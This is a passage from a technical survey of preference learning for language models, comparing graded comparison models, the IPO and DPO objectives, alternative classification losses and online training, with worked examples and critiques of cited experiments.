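so a positive gap shifts probability towards higher grades. Define Φ(d) as the logarithm of the average of exp(g d) under the root law. The fitted rewards minimise

sum of reward² / (2σ²) over answers + sum of [Φ(d) − g d] over comparisons

The first term comes from a Gaussian prior with variance σ² on each reward. Φ is convex for any root law for which the averages exist, so the whole loss is convex and has exactly one minimum. The model's predicted average grade is the slope of Φ at d.

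If the only grades are −1 and 1, Φ(d) is ln cosh(d) and the model is Bradley-Terry, except that the gap is half the log-odds. Other root laws space the rewards differently. The table shows the gap that matches a given average grade when there are many comparisons and the prior has no influence:

| Root law | Average grade 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grades, −1 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.47 | 2.65 |
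| 21 equally spaced grades | 0.27 | 1.60 | 6.93 | 24.0 |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 0.30 | 1.80 | 10.0 | 100 |
| Normal, variance 1/3 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 2.70 | 2.97 |

The root law therefore raises the same difficulty as the link, which is that apart from the unit, the models differ mainly at the end of the scale. Tournesol, a platform where people compare videos, chose 21 grades as a compromise between precision and a manageable set of options.

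Grades can distinguish the two pairs that votes couldn't. If people give the spelling correction an average of 0.1 and the safe medical answer 0.9, the 21-grade model assigns them gaps of 0.27 and 6.93. But the model can't represent an opinion that is both mild and unanimous. At a gap of 0.27, it predicts that 41% of people would favour the misspelt version. The estimated gap depends only on the average grade, so this mismatch doesn't affect it. A developer who converted the gap back into a share of votes would get a badly wrong answer.

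Fageot and colleagues also prove that raising an answer's grade always raises its reward, and that one comparison has a limited effect. If no grade exceeds g_max in size, adding, removing or changing a comparison moves the whole list of rewards by a distance of at most

4√2 × g_max × σ²

With grades from −1 to 1 and σ² = 1, this limit is 5.66. It exists because a comparison pulls on the reward gap with a strength equal to the difference between the predicted and actual grade, which is at most 2 g_max, while the prior pulls back harder the further the rewards move. Both conditions are necessary, since the limit disappears as σ² grows and fails for a normal root law, where a single grade can be arbitrarily large. The limit also holds for plain votes with a Gaussian prior, so it doesn't depend on grading.

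These guarantees apply when each answer has its own separate reward, so an answer that nobody compared gets a reward of zero. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the guarantees fail when answers share features. Suppose the reward is a weight times one feature, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. A vote for A over B lowers the weight, and therefore A's own reward. The paper identifies features that avoid this, such as membership in one of several categories, but neural reward models generally have no such guarantee.

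### Whether people use the scale in the same way

Some annotators call every improvement "much better" and others almost never do, so an average grade reflects the annotators' habits as well as the value of the answer. Whitfill and Slocum also note that the steps of a rating scale may not be equal. Instead of asking for grades, they asked five labellers how much they would pay for each improvement, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The labellers reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better reply. In one example with a high price (6.34 after rescaling), the worse reply was just a spreadsheet error message. In another with a low price (0.13), the better reply was only a little more formal and informative.

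Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's prices by their standard deviation to make labellers comparable. This removes differences in habit, but also any real differences in how much people care. The money was also hypothetical. A model trained on the prices predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices, so the prices aren't pure noise, but the test favours the model trained on prices. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley-Terry because the prices don't follow a logistic distribution. That is weak evidence, because the model's logistic distribution describes the noise on a single pair, not the spread of gaps across a dataset.

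Grades are noisy even within one person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer the second time in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called it "much better" and in 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". There were only 75 comparisons in total, so the difference could be due to chance.

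Training can still benefit from grades that are only roughly comparable. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* turns the stated strength of a preference into a margin that the gap between two answers should exceed, and estimates a noise scale from the prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the best version of this method, which also adjusts for length, won 68% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on one set of prompts and 65% on another, according to a reward model. These results don't show how much of the gain came from the grades.

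Plain votes don't avoid the problem of different scales either. A pooled vote share treats one unit of noise as the same strength of preference for everyone. In the tilted-bars experiment, a one-step difference in quality raised a participant's log-odds of choosing correctly by between 0.45 and 2.70. That difference would lead the least sensitive participant to choose correctly 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%.

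## Maximising log-odds or maximising win probability

Before training a policy on vote shares, the developer has to choose how to convert them into rewards. If the reward is log-odds, improving an answer from 50% to 91% of the votes adds about 2.3, as does improving it from 99% to 99.9%. If the reward is win probability, the first improvement adds 0.41 and the second only 0.009.

### One objective for both scales

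Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues cover both scales with a single objective, called ΨPO. For each prompt, the policy maximises

average of Ψ(P(y over y′)) − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

Here y is an answer from the policy, y′ is an answer from a fixed comparison distribution μ, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. Let g(y) be the average of Ψ(P(y over y′)) over answers y′ drawn from μ. The objective is then ordinary reward maximisation with g as the reward, and the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(g(y)/β).

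Suppose that Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds. Ψ(P(y over y′)) is then the reward gap r(y) − r(y′), so

g(y) = r(y) − average reward under μ

The average is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The resulting policy is the one that standard RLHF and DPO optimise for, and it doesn't depend on μ.

If Ψ(p) = p instead, g(y) is the win probability of y against μ. It lies between 0 and 1, and it depends on μ even if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

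Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation of a model that preference data alone can justify. They require an evaluation to rise with the preference probability on any single pair, and to weight prompts and answers by how often they occur. They prove that only averages of an increasing function of the preference probability meet both requirements. This rules out scoring a model by how well it ranks a fixed set of pairs, but it doesn't settle the choice of Ψ, because the log-odds and the identity are both increasing. They also prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model and without a KL penalty, every increasing Ψ leads to the same optimal policy. The choice therefore matters only when there is a penalty or when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold.

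### Deriving the IPO loss

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises win probability without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Under the optimal ΨPO policy, the log-ratio gap between any two answers is

ρ(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′)) / β

For IPO, g is a win probability, which nobody observes directly, so Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues fit ρ to individual votes. Let I be 1 if the person picks y and 0 if the person picks y′. Training minimises the average of

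(ρ(y, y′) − I/β)²

Since ρ is the difference between one number for y and one number for y′, it can't match every vote. The best squared-error fit gives each answer its average vote, which is its win probability, divided by β. This step requires y and y′ to be independent draws from the same distribution. A dataset that pairs the best of four samples with the worst would not meet this condition.

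Each comparison enters the loss twice, once with the winner as y and once with the loser as y. If ρ now stands for the gap between winner and loser, the two terms average to

½[(ρ − 1/β)² + ρ²] = (ρ − 1/(2β))² + a constant

This is the IPO loss. It grows as ρ moves away from 1/(2β) in either direction, whereas the DPO loss always falls as ρ increases.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes IPO as setting a uniform target of βρ = ½ for every pair. That amplifies the training signal on pairs with a true reward gap below ½ and dampens it on pairs with a larger one. Under the logistic link, a gap of ½ is only a 62% preference, so IPO would dampen most clear preferences. The description fits pairs with a single label. If a pair has many labels and a share p of them favours A, the opposing labels pull ρ both ways, and a fit to that pair alone settles at

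βρ = p − ½

This is a straight line in p, like the gap under the uniform-noise link, but a quarter of the size.

### Why certainty defeats the KL penalty

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue against maximising log-odds with an example in which everyone prefers response A to response B. The Bradley-Terry reward gap d is then infinite. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by exp(d/β), which is also infinite for any finite β. The optimal policy therefore never produces B, no matter how often the reference policy does.

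If the preference is only nearly certain, a large enough β will always keep B. A 99.9% preference multiplies the odds by 10 at β = 3, and a 99.99% preference does the same at β = 4. But developers normally use one β for all prompts. At β = 4, a 60% preference multiplies the odds by just 1.11, so a penalty strong enough for the near-unanimous pairs leaves training with almost no effect on the others.

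Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, worry about the opposite outcome. The optimal policy's log-odds between two answers are the reference policy's log-odds plus d/β, so a finite gap can leave the rejected answer more likely. If the reference policy is 1,000 times as likely to give B as A, and 90% of people prefer A, the optimal policy at β = 1 is still 111 times as likely to give B. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only where this doesn't happen. However, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the two have the same optimum whenever the best-fitting rewards are finite, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, so both methods share the problem.

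The two-answer case shows how differently the objectives behave. Suppose that the reference policy and the comparison distribution are both evenly split between A and B, and everyone prefers A. DPO gives A with probability 1 at every β. For IPO, A's win probability is ¾, because half of its comparisons are with itself and count as even, and B's is ¼. The policy gives A with probability

F(0.5/β)

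where F is the logistic function. This approaches 1 as β shrinks and ½ as β grows. The table extends the calculation to other preferences:

| Share preferring A | Log-odds, β = 0.1 | Log-odds, β = 1 | Log-odds, β = 10 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98.3% | 60.0% | 51.0% | 73.1% | 52.5% | 50.2% |
| 90% | Over 99.99% | 90.0% | 55.5% | 98.2% | 59.9% | 51.0% |
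| 99.9% | Over 99.99% | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.3% | 62.2% | 51.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 62.2% | 51.2% |

Some of IPO's caution comes from a difference in units. Near an even split, log-odds change four times as fast as probability, so IPO at β = 0.1 behaves much like DPO at β = 0.4, which turns a 60% preference into 73.4%. Rescaling β doesn't remove the difference in the bottom rows, where IPO produces almost the same policy for preferences of 99.9% and 100%. A bounded objective doesn't guarantee a cautious policy, since IPO at β = 0.1 still gives A more than 99% of the time in those rows.

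### Experiments with three, four and a thousand answers

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on toy problems with no prompts and no language model. The policy was a list of adjustable scores, one per answer, converted into probabilities. The first tests had three answers. The researchers trained each policy for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, using a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons, and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

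In one dataset, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. DPO converged to always giving A at every β tested, while IPO ended closer to the reference policy at higher β. With a uniform reference policy, the IPO loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at β = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at β = 0.1.

A further test was meant to show that DPO removes any answer that never wins, but the dataset printed in the paper can't show this. It has one vote for A over B, one for B over A and none involving C, so neither the DPO loss nor the IPO loss has any gradient on C's score. The principle is still sound, because if A and B also each beat C once, DPO drives C's probability to zero, while IPO at β = 1 leaves it at 23%.

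The largest test had 1,000 equally good answers and 1,000 random comparisons among them. The ideal policy was therefore the reference policy, which gave every answer the same probability. On average, about 230 answers in such a dataset have only losses, and about 230 have only wins. DPO concentrated on a few of the winners and stayed far from the reference policy even at high β. At low β, it gave some losers a probability of about e⁻⁵⁷. IPO also did badly at low β but came close to the ideal at high β. With 100 answers, IPO came close to the ideal with a fraction of the comparisons DPO needed. The design of these tests favours IPO, because a method that ignored the data would have scored perfectly.

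The four-answer test is the most interesting, because the two methods chose different answers. The preferences were as follows, with the last two columns calculated for evenly spread comparisons:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Win probability | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% | 49.8% | 0.60 |
| B | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 37.8% | −1.15 |
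| C | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 43.8% | −0.27 |
| D | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 68.8% | 0.82 |

At β = 0.1, IPO picked D, which beats every other answer, while DPO picked A, which loses to both C and D. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to A's 99% win rate against B, which heavily skews the preference in A's favour.

That explanation doesn't hold if each pair is equally common and training runs to the optimum. D leads A on average log-odds as well as on win probability. DPO calculates neither here, because these preferences contain a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) and no Bradley-Terry rewards can match them. It finds the closest fit instead. The proof in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that this fit orders answers by win probability. The fitted reward of D is about 0.85 above that of A, so at β = 0.1 DPO's optimal policy is nearly 5,000 times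 as likely to give D. For A to rank first, the data would need to compare A with B more than 20 times as often as any other pair. A skewed sample or incomplete training could therefore explain the reported result.

A near-certain win can still distort the log-odds objective. If A beat B 99.6% of the time, A's win probability would barely change but its average log-odds would be the highest, though DPO would still choose D.

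Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that when both answers in a pair are drawn independently from μ, each answer's average predicted win probability must equal its actual one at DPO's optimum. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win probability, so DPO and IPO rank the answers in the same order relative to the reference policy. With enough data, the two methods differ only in how far apart they place the answers.

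### How far the premises hold

The argument applies less to RLHF than to DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a separate reward model usually underfits unanimous votes, which keeps its reward gaps finite and lets the KL penalty still constrain the policy. DPO loses this accidental protection by removing the reward model.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, build on the same point, that any reward model with finite outputs predicts probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. They therefore train a reward model first and then fit βρ to its reward gaps with a squared loss. IPO is the special case in which every winner has a reward of 1 and every loser a reward of 0 (the target is then twice IPO's, which a change in β absorbs). But a finite gap can still be too large for the penalty to matter. At β = 0.1, a gap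 that corresponds to a 99% preference multiplies the odds by about 10²⁰. Xu and Kankanhalli found such gaps in about a fifth of Nemotron's pairs.

Stopping training early also keeps DPO's gaps finite. Fisch and colleagues prove that, if each answer has its own parameter and appears in only one pair, β affects how quickly DPO approaches its extreme solution but not the solution itself. In that solution, every rejected answer has a probability of zero. The preferred answers only have to keep some probability, so nearly all the probability can move to answers that aren't in the data.

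They show how this could happen with a simple model that ignores word order. Suppose two answers are identical except that the preferred one contains "safe" where the other contains "sure". DPO raises the probability of "safe" in every position, and eventually the most likely answer is "safe" repeated. The preferred answer loses probability faster when the two answers are similar. A developer who stops training early enough to protect such pairs may undertrain the policy on pairs with larger differences. In this model, IPO moves the word probabilities in the same direction, but it stops once ρ reaches its target.

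The premise that preferences are certain is the hardest to defend as a claim about people. If annotators answer at random just 1% of the time, no true share can exceed 99.5%, and no true log-odds can exceed 5.3. Most of the certainty in training data comes from having only one label per pair. IPO limits the resulting error but doesn't correct it. If an 80% preference looks unanimous in a small sample, IPO at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by 148 instead of the 20 justified by the true share. Label smoothing also makes DPO's target finite, so a bounded Ψ isn't the only remedy.

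### What IPO gives up

Since IPO's reward is a win probability, it depends on which other answers were in the comparison set. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds and 75% of people prefer A to B. If the data compare only these two answers, IPO at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of A against B by 12. Now add an answer C, which loses to A 99.9% of the time and to B 99.7%. If C makes up 90% of the sampled answers, and A and B 5% each, the factor drops to 1.3, because A and B both win nearly all their comparisons and so have almost equal win probabilities. DPO's factor is 59,049 with either dataset, because with enough data it recovers the same Bradley-Terry rewards. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO is independent of sampling in this way only if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly.

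The comparison distribution can change which answer IPO favours. Suppose that A beats B, C and D 51% of the time each, while B beats C and D 99% of the time each. With evenly spread comparisons, A's win probability is 51% and B's is 74%, so IPO favours B although A beats every rival. Chen and colleagues prove that no single comparison distribution avoids this for all possible preferences. When one answer beats all the others, some distribution does put it first, but that distribution compares answers mostly with the strongest one, so the developer must already know a good deal about the preferences to choose it.

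Such reversals can't happen if preferences strengthen along the ranking, meaning that the best answer is preferred over the worst at least as strongly as over anything in between, and so on down the list. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model both satisfy this condition, so under them the comparison distribution changes only the gaps between answers. Chen and colleagues show that, when a few good answers compete with a long tail of bad ones, sampling the better answers more often widens the gaps among the good ones, which makes the resulting policy less diverse.

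IPO's bound also limits how much training can correct. Two win probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so IPO can multiply the odds between two answers by at most exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the reference policy is a million times as likely to give a dangerous answer as a safe one, the dangerous answer remains more likely at either setting, even if everyone prefers the safe one.

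Another weakness of IPO is that its loss doesn't constrain the probabilities of answers outside the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three answers, only two of which appear in the data. The loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two, but the third could have a probability of 1% or 99% without changing the loss. The bound on ρ therefore doesn't keep the whole policy close to the reference.

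*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) identifies another drawback, which DPO shares. Both losses depend only on ρ, which is zero when the policy matches the reference, and for almost any set of votes, minimising either loss moves ρ away from zero. Suppose that 75% of people prefer A and the reference policy already gives A 75% of the time. At β = 1, IPO raises this to 79% and DPO to 90%. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, no loss in a broad family that includes both can improve the policy on prompts where the reference is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference is already ideal. This is a flaw only if the ideal policy gives answers in some fixed proportion, such as the proportion of people who prefer them. For a developer who wants the most popular answer every time, the shift towards A is an improvement.

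A lower IPO loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate, either. For example, raising ρ above its target increases the loss, even if it makes the preferred answer more likely. Zhang and Ranganath therefore put the IPO loss in a different class from the objective behind it. They also found that optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

### Training on the policy's own answers

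Developers often collect new comparisons from the latest model and train again, so the comparison distribution changes with the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) analyses a version of IPO that always draws both answers from the current policy. It proves that the method's only stationary point is the equilibrium of a game in which each of two policies is chosen to maximise its win probability against the other, minus a KL penalty. Nash learning targets the same kind of solution, which does not depend on an arbitrary fixed dataset. Online DPO generally has different stationary points. When only two answers are possible, it shares online IPO's stationary point only if people are evenly split between them.

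Calandriello and colleagues also propose IPO-MD, which samples from a mixture of the current and reference policies. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* bases one of its training methods on IPO-MD.

Training may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Chen and colleagues study a process in which each round trains a policy to the IPO optimum, and the new policy then supplies some of the next round's comparisons. Suppose three answers form a cycle, each beating the next 75% of the time. At equilibrium, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. If the reference policy is fixed and all comparisons come from the latest policy, their condition for instability is met when β is below about 0.14. At β = 0.1, a policy that starts slightly off balance keeps moving around the cycle. The equilibrium becomes stable again if half of the comparisons come from a fixed source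 that gives the three answers equally often, or if each round moves the policy's log-probabilities only halfway to the new optimum.

Replacing the reference policy causes a different problem, even without a cycle. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B, the first reference policy is evenly split, and β = 0.1. One round of IPO raises the probability of A to 73%. If each new policy becomes the reference for the next round, every round adds another 1 to the log-odds. A's probability is 99.3% after five rounds and 99.995% after ten, because the bound limits the change in each round but not the total. Mixing the original reference policy back in restores a limit. If the original and the latest policy have equal weight in the log-probabilities, the probability of A levels off at 88%.

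Chen and colleagues prove that the collapse onto one answer also occurs with more answers if preferences strengthen along the ranking, and they find similar behaviour with DPO. They simulated both problems with preferences derived from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people scored answers on several attributes. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they picked one attribute at random and used the logistic link to convert the difference in scores into a preference probability. This gave 118 sets of four answers with a cycle and 4,924 with preferences that strengthen along the ranking. Over 3,000 rounds, relying more heavily on the latest policy made the policy swing more widely in the cyclic sets and give one answer almost always in the others. The simulations applied the formula for IPO's optimum directly and trained no language model. The evidence is stronger for the collapse than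 for the swings, because picking a different attribute for each pair can create cycles that would not arise if people judged the answers as a whole.

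## Training losses that replace the logistic one

The DPO and IPO losses both depend on a comparison only through βρ, the log-ratio gap scaled by β. Tang and colleagues extend this to a family of losses, generalized preference optimization (GPO), which minimises the average of f(βρ) over all comparisons, with f taken from the literature on binary classification. The classifier predicts which of two answers a person preferred, and it is correct when βρ is positive.

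Tang and colleagues prove that, for any such f, the policy with the lowest loss is also the best KL-penalised policy for a reward function fitted with f. Changing the loss therefore changes the rewards in the RLHF objective but leaves the rest of the objective the same.

### How six losses treat large gaps

In the table, the pull is again the strength with which a label widens its own gap, so a negative pull narrows it.

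| Loss | f(βρ) | Pull at βρ = −5 | Pull at 0 | Pull at 5 | As the gap grows, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | ln(1 + exp(−βρ)) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.007 | Keeps pushing, more and more weakly |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − βρ) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Stops at βρ = 1 |
| Squared (IPO) | (βρ − 1)² | 12 | 2 | −8 | Reverses past βρ = 1 |
| Exponential | exp(−βρ) | 148 | 1 | 0.007 | Keeps pushing, more and more weakly |
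| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − βρ)² | 12 | 2 | 0 | Stops at βρ = 1 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(βρ))² | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.00009 | Keeps pushing, more and more weakly |

(This squared loss has its target at ρ = 1/β, twice the target in the original IPO loss, so it matches IPO with β halved.)

Tang and colleagues repeated the test in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives A, B and C equal probability. Under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the policy converged to always giving A. The other three losses kept it closer to the reference. A's final probability works out to 67% under the hinge and truncated quadratic losses and 56% under the squared loss.

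The losses differ even more when a label contradicts the policy. At a gap of −5, the exponential loss has a gradient 148 times as large as at zero, while the Savage loss has almost no gradient. In direct training every pair starts at a gap of zero, so a pair reaches −5 only if training on other pairs moves it there.

The Savage loss isn't convex, although Tang and colleagues list it among convex losses. It never exceeds 1, and a convex function bounded above on the whole real line must be constant. The magnitude of its gradient peaks at 0.30, at a gap of −ln 2 (about −0.69). Below that gap, its second derivative is negative and its gradient shrinks, so it shares the strengths and weaknesses of the Cauchy link and the lapse rate. The theorem about optimal policies still covers this loss because it doesn't depend on convexity.

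### Which losses are likelihoods of a link

If a loss is the negative log-likelihood of a link, exp(−f(d)) is the probability of the observed choice at a gap of d. The probabilities of the two possible choices must then add up to 1:

exp(−f(d)) + exp(−f(−d)) = 1

Only the logistic loss passes this test. Under the hinge loss, the two answers' probabilities sum to 0.74 at a gap of 0 and 1.14 at a gap of 1, when they should always sum to 1. Under the exponential loss, the probability exp(−exp(−d)) is the cumulative distribution function of a Gumbel variable, but it gives each answer only a 37% chance at a gap of 0. Multiplying the losses that fail by a constant doesn't make the probabilities sum to 1 at every gap.

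The other five are only classification losses, though each still implies a gap for a given vote share. These are the gaps that minimise each loss for a single pair with many labels:

| Loss | 60% prefer A | 90% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.41 | 2.20 | 6.91 |
| Savage | 0.41 | 2.20 | 6.91 |
| Exponential | 0.20 | 1.10 | 3.45 |
| Squared, truncated quadratic | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

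The Savage loss is the squared error of the logistic link's prediction, so it recovers the log-odds just as the logistic loss does. The hinge loss gives the same reward gap for any majority, so at β = 1 it multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 2.7 whether 51% or 99.9% of people prefer that answer.

### Why the losses agree near the reference policy

Training starts at ρ = 0. If f is smooth there, a Taylor expansion gives

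f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βρ + ½f″(0)β²ρ²

The slope f′(0) is negative, so the linear term rewards raising the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The quadratic term penalises any movement away from the reference policy. Completing the square turns the expression into a multiple of (β′ρ − 1)² plus a constant, with

β′ = β × f″(0)/|f′(0)|

Near zero, every smooth loss with positive curvature there approximates a squared loss with a rescaled β. The ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| is ½ for the logistic and Savage losses and 1 for the exponential, squared and truncated quadratic losses. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, so its expansion has no quadratic penalty.

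The approximation holds over a wide range. At βρ = 0.5, it is within about 3% of the true value for all the smooth losses. With β = 0.1, a policy at that point has multiplied the odds of the preferred answer by 148. At βρ = 5, the approximation for the logistic loss is 1.32 and the true value is 0.007, so the choice of loss matters much only at such large values of βρ.

The quadratic term resembles the KL penalty but is computed on different answers. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence equals the gradient of the average of ½ρ² if both answers come from the current policy. In offline training the answers come from a fixed dataset, so the penalty can miss changes in the policy on other answers. When they trained a summarisation model with the squared loss, the average of ½ρ² tracked the KL divergence well at large β and poorly at small β. In the region they highlight,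 both grew about a hundredfold, the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3, although they describe the KL divergence as varying by an order of magnitude more than the penalty.

### Comparing the losses at their best β

For a controlled comparison, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons of summaries and treated its judgements as ground truth. They relabelled the dataset with it and trained smaller policies on the new labels with each loss. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with one of two learning rates and a β from 0.01 to 100. Every 2,000 steps, they used the preference model to compare the policy's summaries with those of a strong fixed policy on 256 prompts.

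As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell under every loss. The peaks were about equally high and came at about the same KL divergence. The best β was around 1 for the squared and truncated quadratic losses and mostly around 10 for the others. At large β, those two losses kept the policy closest to its starting point.

The Taylor expansion explains only part of this. It predicts that the logistic loss needs twice the β of the squared loss, not ten times, and that the exponential loss needs the same β as the squared loss. How the losses behave at larger gaps probably accounts for some of the rest. The estimates of the best β are also rough, since Tang and colleagues elsewhere put the best overall β for the logistic loss at about 1.

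A second experiment used the original human labels for training, and a prompted PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries. Every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, their peaks were similar, and they performed mostly alike at β = 0.1. Both experiments used one task and fairly small policies, but they give little reason to expect that changing the shape of the loss alone would produce a better model.

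Tuning β also changes how fast the model learns. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to ρ contains an extra factor of β. A small β is supposed to let the policy move further from the reference, but at a fixed learning rate it also shrinks every step. Suppose that training on a pair effectively stops once its gradient falls below some threshold τ. The log-ratio gap then ends at

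ρ = (1/β) × ln(β/τ − 1)

This is largest when β is about 4.6τ. If β is below 2τ, the pair never moves. Kruzhilov found this pattern when training a 4-billion-parameter model with plain gradient descent. The KL divergence per token was 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, and it hardly moved at the smallest values of β. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam hide much of the effect.

The problem doesn't show up in the loss curve. In another of Kruzhilov's experiments, doubling β and halving the learning rate barely changed the validation loss, but changed the KL divergence by a factor of about 3 and the win rate on a chat benchmark by about 14 percentage points. Dividing the DPO loss by β removes the extra factor of β in the gradient without changing the optimum.

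Comparisons between losses have the same difficulty. The pulls at zero in the first table range from 0.25 to 2, so with plain gradient descent the squared loss starts eight times as fast as the Savage loss. Even the same loss can have different gradients when written in two ways: at β = 0.1, those of (ρ − 1/(2β))² are 100 times as large as those of (βρ − ½)², although both have the same minimum. Developers still search for good settings by trial; *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes sweeps of β, the learning rate and the batch size for DPO.

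### Larger comparisons of DPO variants

The most careful comparison is by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained models with eight losses and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Four of the losses compare the two answers with each other: DPO, IPO, SimPO (which drops the reference policy and adjusts for length) and ORPO (which uses the odds of producing an answer instead of its probability relative to the reference policy).

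On Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries between 90.2% and 91.6% of the time with each of these four losses. On a harder chat benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 19.0% with DPO, 19.1% with IPO, 20.9% with ORPO and 21.5% with SimPO. The margins of error were about ±2 points. DPO and IPO treat unanimous pairs very differently in theory, but their scores were almost identical after tuning.

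*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) covers more variants with less tuning. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, on preference pairs that the model had generated from school maths problems. DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems, the hinge loss 49.9%, a GPO loss 51.0% and IPO 52.4%. After correction for multiple comparisons, only SimPO, at 38.2%, differed significantly from DPO. Li concludes that the choice of loss changes accuracy by about one percentage point.

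The experimental design doesn't support a conclusion this strong. Li states that five runs per variant were enough to detect a difference of one point. But results typically varied by about two points between runs, so the difference would have to be about seven points for the corrected test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The runs also weren't fully independent, because a bug kept the training data in the same order for every random seed. When Li corrected the bug and retrained five methods three times each, IPO reached 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6. The difference between these two methods looks real at this β.

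This result did not carry over to a larger model. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored highest with 85.8%, while DPO scored 83.9% and IPO 81.4%. The differences also shrank on harder problems. Five methods that were 19.3 points apart on the school problems at 1.5 billion parameters were only 0.54 points apart on competition problems. Li used each method's published default settings, so a low score could reflect an unsuitable β rather than the shape of the loss. The experiment also didn't test how each loss behaves when human preferences are nearly unanimous, because the pairs contained no human judgements.

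### What a low DPO loss guarantees

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, relate the DPO loss to contextual preference accuracy. They define this accuracy as the share of judgements for which the policy has raised the odds of the preferred answer against the other, compared with the reference policy. If the loss is e above the lowest that any predictor can achieve, the accuracy is at most √(2e) below its maximum. An excess loss of 0.02 therefore allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points, and an excess of 0.0002 allows up to 2.

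The excess can't always reach zero, because reward gaps must sum to zero around any three answers and the true log-odds may not. Wills and colleagues measure this failure by adding up the true log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A. They square the sum and average it over random triples to get a quantity I. With a flexible enough network, the lowest possible excess is at most I/24. It is at least δ²I/6 if all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ.

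In the earlier cycle, each of three answers beats the next with probability 2/3. If the answers are equally common, the theorem implies that the lowest possible excess is between 0.018 and 0.040. The exact value is 0.038.

Preferences don't need to form a cycle to cause this problem. Under a normal link, two 90% preferences in a chain imply a 99.5% preference between the ends. The log-odds around that triple add up to −0.86 rather than 0, so DPO can't fit these preferences exactly, even though a single set of rewards explains them. The theory is least informative about near-unanimous preferences. If probabilities can be as high as 99.9%, δ is at most 0.001 and the lower bound is almost zero. The assumptions also exclude complete unanimity.

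### When both answers become less likely

Even perfect contextual preference accuracy does not measure how likely either answer is. If the preferred and rejected answers each start with a probability of 10%, training could raise the preferred answer to 20% and cut the rejected one to 2%. It could also cut them to 5% and 0.5%, with the lost probability going to answers that nobody compared. In both cases ρ is ln 10, so every loss in the GPO family has the same value for both outcomes. Wills and colleagues acknowledge that both answers can become less likely while their ratio improves.

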